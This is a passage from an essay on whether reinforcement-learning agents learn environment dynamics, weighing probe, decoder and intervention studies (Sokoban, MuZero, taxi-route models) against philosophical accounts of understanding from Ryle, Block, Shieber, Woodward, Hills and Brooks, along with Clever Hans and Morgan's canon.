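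A failed behavioural test is weaker evidence against learned dynamics than it appears. An observer who saw Leela miss a checkmate in two might conclude that it couldn't look ahead, even though the network had represented the winning line.

### Decoding without intervening

In Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, the agents forage for food and water on a 96 × 96 grid while avoiding predators. They see only their surroundings. When an agent dies, it starts again in a new arena. Each agent is a recurrent network trained with PPO, and it also has to estimate its position relative to its starting point.

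The agents first explored in loops that returned to the start, then travelled more directly between food patches they had found. They tended to go back to patches that they had visited recently or that had provided more food. A decoder given a network's activations could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers call a strong indicator of planning.

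I would give this less weight than the Sokoban results.

An agent that travels regularly between known patches has a predictable future, like the Key2Door agent with a habit. The training also explicitly rewarded a good estimate of the present position, which helps in predicting later ones. The decoder was itself a recurrent network, so it can compute far more of the prediction than a linear probe can. Training the same decoder on the agent's recent path alone would be a useful control. Interventions could then test whether changing the decoded destination changes where the agent goes.

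Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it is very difficult to tell implicit planning from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone. Their agents' use of past visits is good evidence of memory, which an agent needs in an arena that it can't see all at once. But remembering where the food was involves representing the state rather than the dynamics.

### An explicit model that is accurate near home

MuZero has a separate model of its environment, so researchers can test the model's predictions without a probe. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a simulated lunar landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic.

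MuZero's model isn't trained to predict the next observation, so the researchers judged it by its predictions of reward. They compared the discounted reward over $h$ steps in the environment, $v_h^{\pi}(s)$, with the total that the model predicted for the same actions, $\hat v_h^{\pi}(s)$:

$$\bigl|v_h^{\pi}(s) - \hat v_h^{\pi}(s)\bigr|$$

Each term is an average over the action sequences the policy $\pi$ might produce. The test is therefore lenient, because overestimates for some sequences can cancel underestimates for others.

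The model was still generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. This limited how much planning with the model could improve the agent's behaviour. In Key2Door, a model trained only on the best policy's experience might predict a reward at the door even when the agent doesn't have the key, and planning with that model could send the agent straight to the door.

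MuZero partly avoids such mistakes because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates as likely, and the model is more accurate for those actions. Planning substantially improved the agents' scores over the policy network alone. But He and colleagues suspect that the model may mainly give the agent a more powerful way to represent its policy and values, and provide only limited help in finding better policies. Like a habit, an explicit model can thus work least well in situations the agent rarely encounters.

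### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Sequence models, such as the networks behind chatbots, provide further evidence that good performance doesn't require a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns, and probes could recover the current intersection from their activations.

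The researchers then tested whether the networks allowed the same turns after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was also the same. The networks often failed, much like the Brute in Atari games. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it included many streets that don't exist. Forced detours made many of the routes fail, although networks trained on random walks failed less often than those trained on the shortest routes.

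In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' paths well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the laws that best fit them differed from one set of solar systems to another.

These networks are only an analogy for reinforcement-learning policies. They learned to continue sequences that someone else had collected, whereas an agent learns which actions earn rewards, and its actions affect the data it learns from. In one respect this makes the results more worrying for claims that policies learn the dynamics, since a network trained to predict what comes next would seem more likely to learn them than one trained only to act. However, an agent can be penalised for trying to drive down a street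 that does not exist, while a taxi network receives no penalty for inventing one.

### Are interventions circular?

Researchers often count an intervention as successful if the agent acts as though the world had changed to match the edited activations. Richens and colleagues object that using this to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because assuming that the agent will adapt correctly to such changes is nearly the same as assuming that it already has a causal world model.

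This is a good reason not to assume that the agent will adapt, but Bush and colleagues measured how often it did and compared the result with the result for random vectors. The result could have been different, as it was for most of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues tried in 2024. If adapting to enough changes requires a causal model, seeing an agent adapt to them is evidence that it has one. Richens and colleagues reason similarly when they infer a model from success at many goals.

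A more serious problem is that an agent with a general reactive rule can also pass this test, just as it passes a comparison of its actions with and without the key. If a Key2Door agent follows such a rule and we edit its activations at location 5 to represent not having the key, it will turn round even if it hasn't learned where any move leads.

An intervention is better evidence of learned dynamics if it changes what the network represents about the effect of an action. Jenner and colleagues came close to doing this when they blocked information about what a piece could do after its next move. In Sokoban, an investigator could alter the kernels that extend a rightward push by one square so that they extend it by two. If the agent uses these kernels to predict where boxes will go, it should then plan routes for boxes that slide two squares at a time.

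## Whether passing the tests amounts to understanding

Suppose an agent acts well in unfamiliar states and finds good routes to new goals, and investigators have found part of a transition function in its weights. Whether it understands its environment still depends partly on what understanding requires, which philosophers disagree about. Most of the views below come from writing about people, animals or conversation, so applying them to an agent in a corridor takes some extrapolation.

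### Many performances instead of one

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when we call someone intelligent, we are saying what they can do and would do in other circumstances, not describing a hidden event behind their actions. If a soldier hits a bull's-eye, we find out whether it was luck or skill by looking at his later shots, how he copes when the wind or range changes, and what advice he gives his neighbour. One shot tells us very little, but Ryle thinks a modest number of varied performances is usually enough to decide.

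The variety matters because a skill shows itself in many different ways. In one of his examples, a skater insists that the ice will hold, but stays near the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. These actions are better evidence of what he believes than his repeating the claim. Similarly, seeing a Key2Door agent turn back when it doesn't have the key adds a new kind of evidence, which seeing it walk from the key to the door for the thousandth time does not.

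Ryle thinks intelligence requires more than good results. A clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them", he writes, meaning that the performer notices lapses, corrects them and builds on what worked. A skill differs from a habit because each performance changes the next instead of copying the last. For example, a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark learns how to walk on them as he goes.

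This third meaning of "habit" covers much of reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments described earlier froze the agent's weights before testing it. A frozen agent without memory can't change after a mistake, so by this standard everything it does is a habit, even if it follows the correct rule "left without the key, right with it". The maze agent that walks into the same wall until the episode ends is an extreme case. The standard seems too strict if we want to know what an agent learned during training, since a person who lost the ability to form new memories might still know how to play chess.

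Ryle also denies that intelligent action has to follow an inner act of consulting rules. Someone can consult rules intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act to guide it, nobody could start. A boy can learn chess by noticing which moves other players accept, without being able to state a rule. A boy who can recite the rules but can't make the moves doesn't know how to play. An agent whose policy ignores its accurate world model is like the boy who can only recite the rules, and an agent that acts well without planning may be like the boy who plays without being able to state them.

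### A table that can hold a conversation

In 1981, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no amount of behaviour is enough for intelligence. His main target was a view that he derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. The argument against it runs as follows:

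1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
3. A machine that stores this list can find a conversation that matches what the two sides have typed so far and print the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything.
4. This machine isn't intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.
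5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and the way a system produces its behaviour matters too.

We could easily build such a machine in Key2Door. The environment has only fourteen observations, so a table with one action for each can match the best policy everywhere.

Block doesn't specify what kind of processing is good enough. He says only that the table lacks the necessary "richness", and that beings whose minds work very differently from ours could still be intelligent. In his chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. His play looks brilliant, but each grandmaster is really playing the other.

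Copying another agent's outputs during training doesn't by itself put a network in the same position as Jones, who can't play better than the grandmasters whose moves he repeats. In the Procgen experiments, some of the distilled networks did better on new levels than the agents they had copied.

### Is the table too large to matter?

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ stored strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) allowed longer messages and estimated about $10^{17{,}500}$ entries.

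Block replies that size is irrelevant because the view he attacks is about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute it. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size, they have accepted that internal processing matters.

That is a good defence of the philosophical claim, but someone testing a real agent needs to rule out only tables that could exist. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, showed that behaviour can do this. He took an estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits and generously raised it to $10^{200}$. The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of conversation, so a table that fits in the universe runs out after about

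$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670 \text{ bits}$$

English carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

The tester also has to show that the machine has a general capacity and wasn't lucky. Shieber suggests drawing $k$ test conversations at random from all possible conversations. Suppose a machine counts as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and passes only if it does so in more than three-quarters of the sample. The probability of passing a machine without the capacity is then below $e^{-k/16}$, which for 1,000 conversations is less than one in $10^{27}$.

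His argument is strong against memorisation in conversation, but games can be much smaller. The simplest maze in the random-reward experiments had more than 200 billion possible arrangements. A table that stored one of four moves for each would take up at least 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The size of the universe therefore doesn't rule out such a table, and we have to compare it with the agent's memory instead. A network whose weights take up 50 megabytes can't contain the table entry by entry, although it could still contain a short reactive rule.

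Random sampling is also a poor safeguard against concentrated mistakes. In Key2Door, an agent that can move freely from the usual start can reach twelve of the fourteen observations. The habit of walking right from location 3 onwards is wrong in four of those twelve, so an agent with this habit acts correctly in two-thirds of them and would have a "general capacity" if the threshold were one half. Shieber allows for other thresholds, but a program such as KataGo would still pass a stricter one, because its known failures occur in positions that random sampling would rarely produce.

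### Does it matter who made the table?

Premise 4 is appealing largely because, if people wrote every reply, the cleverness seems to belong to them. McDermott points out that the table could instead be generated automatically. Scientists could write a program that models a human mind, and an automatic procedure could then convert it into an equivalent table by working out all its replies in advance. He sees the table as an optimised version of that program, so anyone who would grant mental states to the program should also grant them to the table.

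Block had already denied that the programmers were essential. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came about by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

The corridor makes the two positions easier to compare. Suppose an agent plans with a correct model of Key2Door. An engineer runs the planner once for each observation, stores the fourteen resulting actions in a table and deletes the planner. The table produces the same behaviour as the planner. But if we moved the reward from the door to location 0 and gave both the new location, the planner would find the new route, while the table would still move the agent right once it has the key, because it kept the planner's fourteen actions but not its ability to work out new ones.

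McDermott could reply that the conversion wasn't complete, since his table covers every input within the time limit. We could add entries for every goal and for every change of rules that someone might announce. No test within those limits would distinguish the table from the planner. Whether the larger table understands the corridor would depend on whether working out an answer in advance is as good as working it out when someone asks. How the table was made doesn't settle that, so McDermott has weakened premise 4 without showing that it is false.

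An accurate model may not be enough for Block either. He imagines a computer that controls a robot by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, so that the robot does whatever you would do. He thinks that when you do philosophy, the computer only calculates trajectories. He admits that his case for this is incomplete, and it relies more on intuition than the table argument does.

### Knowing what would have happened

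Another tradition connects understanding with the ability to say what would happen if things were different. James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a causal explanation has to let us answer such questions. To explain why a reward followed a step to the right, we have to know which changes would have altered the reward, such as taking away the key, and which would have made no difference.

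Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) describes understanding as a group of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the right conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases where the details have changed. A pupil who has only heard from a teacher that an answer is correct may know this but lack these abilities.

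A Key2Door agent can't explain anything in words, so Hills's full account excludes it. If we keep only the abilities that don't need language, we can ask the agent's critic or world model for predictions:

- What reward would a step right from location 6 bring if the agent didn't have the key?
- Where would the agent be if it had gone left at location 4 instead of right?
- What would happen if each step worked only half the time?

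An accurate critic can help with the first question, because its action values differ with and without the key. Answering the second requires knowing the dynamics. The third is about different dynamics, so an agent could know the ordinary corridor perfectly and still be unable to answer it. This suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and that having learned the dynamics is one level among several.

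However, Block's argument also applies to the view that correct answers are sufficient for understanding, because a table could store the answers to any finite list of questions about what would have happened. A defender of the counterfactual account therefore has to add a claim about internal processing, namely that the answers must come from something that represents how the parts of the environment depend on each other.

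### Skill without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that skilled action needs an internal model. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described mobile robots he had built from simple layers, each connecting sensors to movement. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers shared no map. He argued that using the world as its own model works better, because a robot that keeps looking doesn't need to predict what it will see.

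This works in Key2Door when the key bit is visible, but when the bit is hidden, looking again doesn't help.

Irreversible actions are harder for this approach. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can see the mistake only after making it. A reactive rule might still avoid such pushes, but it would have to recognise them from the board beforehand, and in hard levels that may take as much computation as predicting the result.

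Brooks's robots support the claim that some competent behaviour doesn't require a model, but they don't show that agents never form one. The theorem about agents that achieve many deep goals shows that the policies of some competent agents determine the dynamics.

The table is a rough guide to how someone holding each view would judge four agents in the corridor. None of these writers discussed Key2Door, so the entries are extrapolations.

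| Agent | Ryle | Block | Woodward and Hills, without the verbal abilities | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks right from location 3 out of habit | No understanding, only drill | Probably none | None about the key's effect at the door | Skilled only on its usual path |
| Follows "left without the key, right with it" | Some know-how, but it doesn't learn from mistakes | Doubtful, because the processing is so simple | None about where moves lead | Has all that the task needs |
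| Looks up the best move for every goal | Much the same, over a wider range | None | Depends on whether stored answers count | Skilled, but with a needlessly large memory |
| Plans with learned dynamics | Know-how, especially if it also corrects its mistakes | Possible | Yes, for the effects of moves | Has more than the task needs |

Much of the disagreement in the second and third rows is about what the word "understanding" means. All four views fit the same description of what these agents store and what they will do.

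### A horse and a rule about simple explanations

Comparative psychologists have long had to interpret clever behaviour in animals. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping with his hoof, and a group of experts found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans was usually right when he could see someone who knew the answer and usually wrong otherwise. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner made a tiny, involuntary movement.

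Pfungst found the cause by separating two things that normally went together, the correct answer and a person who knew it. Harder sums would not have revealed the cause, because Hans would have got them right too. The tests that put an agent near the door without the key use the same method, as do the Pong variations that stop the opponent's paddle from following the ball. The method also applies to investigators' tools, since a probe that can work out a fact by itself is rather like a questioner who gives Hans the answer.

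But Hans had learned to read people's movements, which is difficult, and he did it better than the people around him realized. His failure at arithmetic was therefore also evidence of a different skill.

Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a more general rule, now called Morgan's canon, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). It says that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain it. For trained agents, this would mean preferring a habit to a general reactive rule, and a reactive rule to learned dynamics, until the evidence excludes the simpler explanation. The rule is useful because it guards against inferring a mind from neat behaviour alone.

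The canon can also mislead, because explanations can be simple in different ways. Looking up an answer is about as simple as processing can get, so on a strict reading of the canon, we should explain anyone's conversation by Block's table. We reject that explanation because the table would have to be enormous, which means we judge simplicity by how much a system must store as well as by how it processes.

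The world model is sometimes the more economical explanation by that count, even though a list of reactions ranks lower under the canon. In the number-doubling environment that Dong, Luo and Ma constructed, an agent that acts well would need far less memory for the dynamics than for such a list.

Morgan later added that his canon doesn't exclude a higher ability when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. The Sokoban kernels that encode where a push moves a box are evidence of this kind, since investigators found them without relying on how well the agent plays. In Bayesian terms, the canon is advice about the starting odds, which good evidence should still be able to change.

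In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina used the standards of comparative psychology to ask whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, solves problems creatively. She concluded that its search has one important part of creative problem solving, because it builds and evaluates possible scenarios, but that it lacks another, because its abilities don't extend beyond one domain. AlphaGo's designers gave its search the rules of Go, so it could compute what would follow from a move it never played. It therefore met part of the counterfactual standard without having learned the dynamics from experience.

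### When a failure doesn't show ignorance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that our competence covers sentences of any length, even though memory and distraction limit our performance.

Success also needs careful interpretation. Ryle describes a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck because most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position.

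Block distinguishes a disposition to produce output $o$ given input $i$ from a capacity to produce $o$ given both $i$ and an internal state $s$. An agent can therefore have the capacity to act well and still fail because it isn't in the right state.

For example, suppose a Key2Door agent has a perfect model of the corridor but plans only three moves ahead and ignores everything after that. We place it at location 6 without the key. Walking through the door ends the episode with a reward of 0. Any other plan incurs a penalty of at least 0.01 and brings no reward within three moves, because the agent needs eleven moves to fetch the key, return and go through the door. The agent therefore walks through the door without the key, just as an agent acting out of habit would.

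If we let the agent plan eleven moves ahead, it turns left. An agent whose model omits the key would still go right, because it predicts a reward of 1 at the door however far ahead it plans. Changing the planning limit therefore distinguishes two agents that originally made the same mistakes.

Leela's missed sacrifices have a similar explanation, since the network often played the winning move once researchers counteracted its preference for safe play.

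The distinction can also become an excuse, because a defender can blame any failure on unknown interference. Block notes that saying what would happen without the interference requires describing the system's internal mechanisms. Anyone who claims that an agent "really" knows the dynamics should therefore name the limit that caused the failure and predict what happens when it is removed. Delfosse and colleagues tested one such explanation, that agents failed in the simplified Atari games because they misread the picture. They tried object-based agents, and most of these still did badly.
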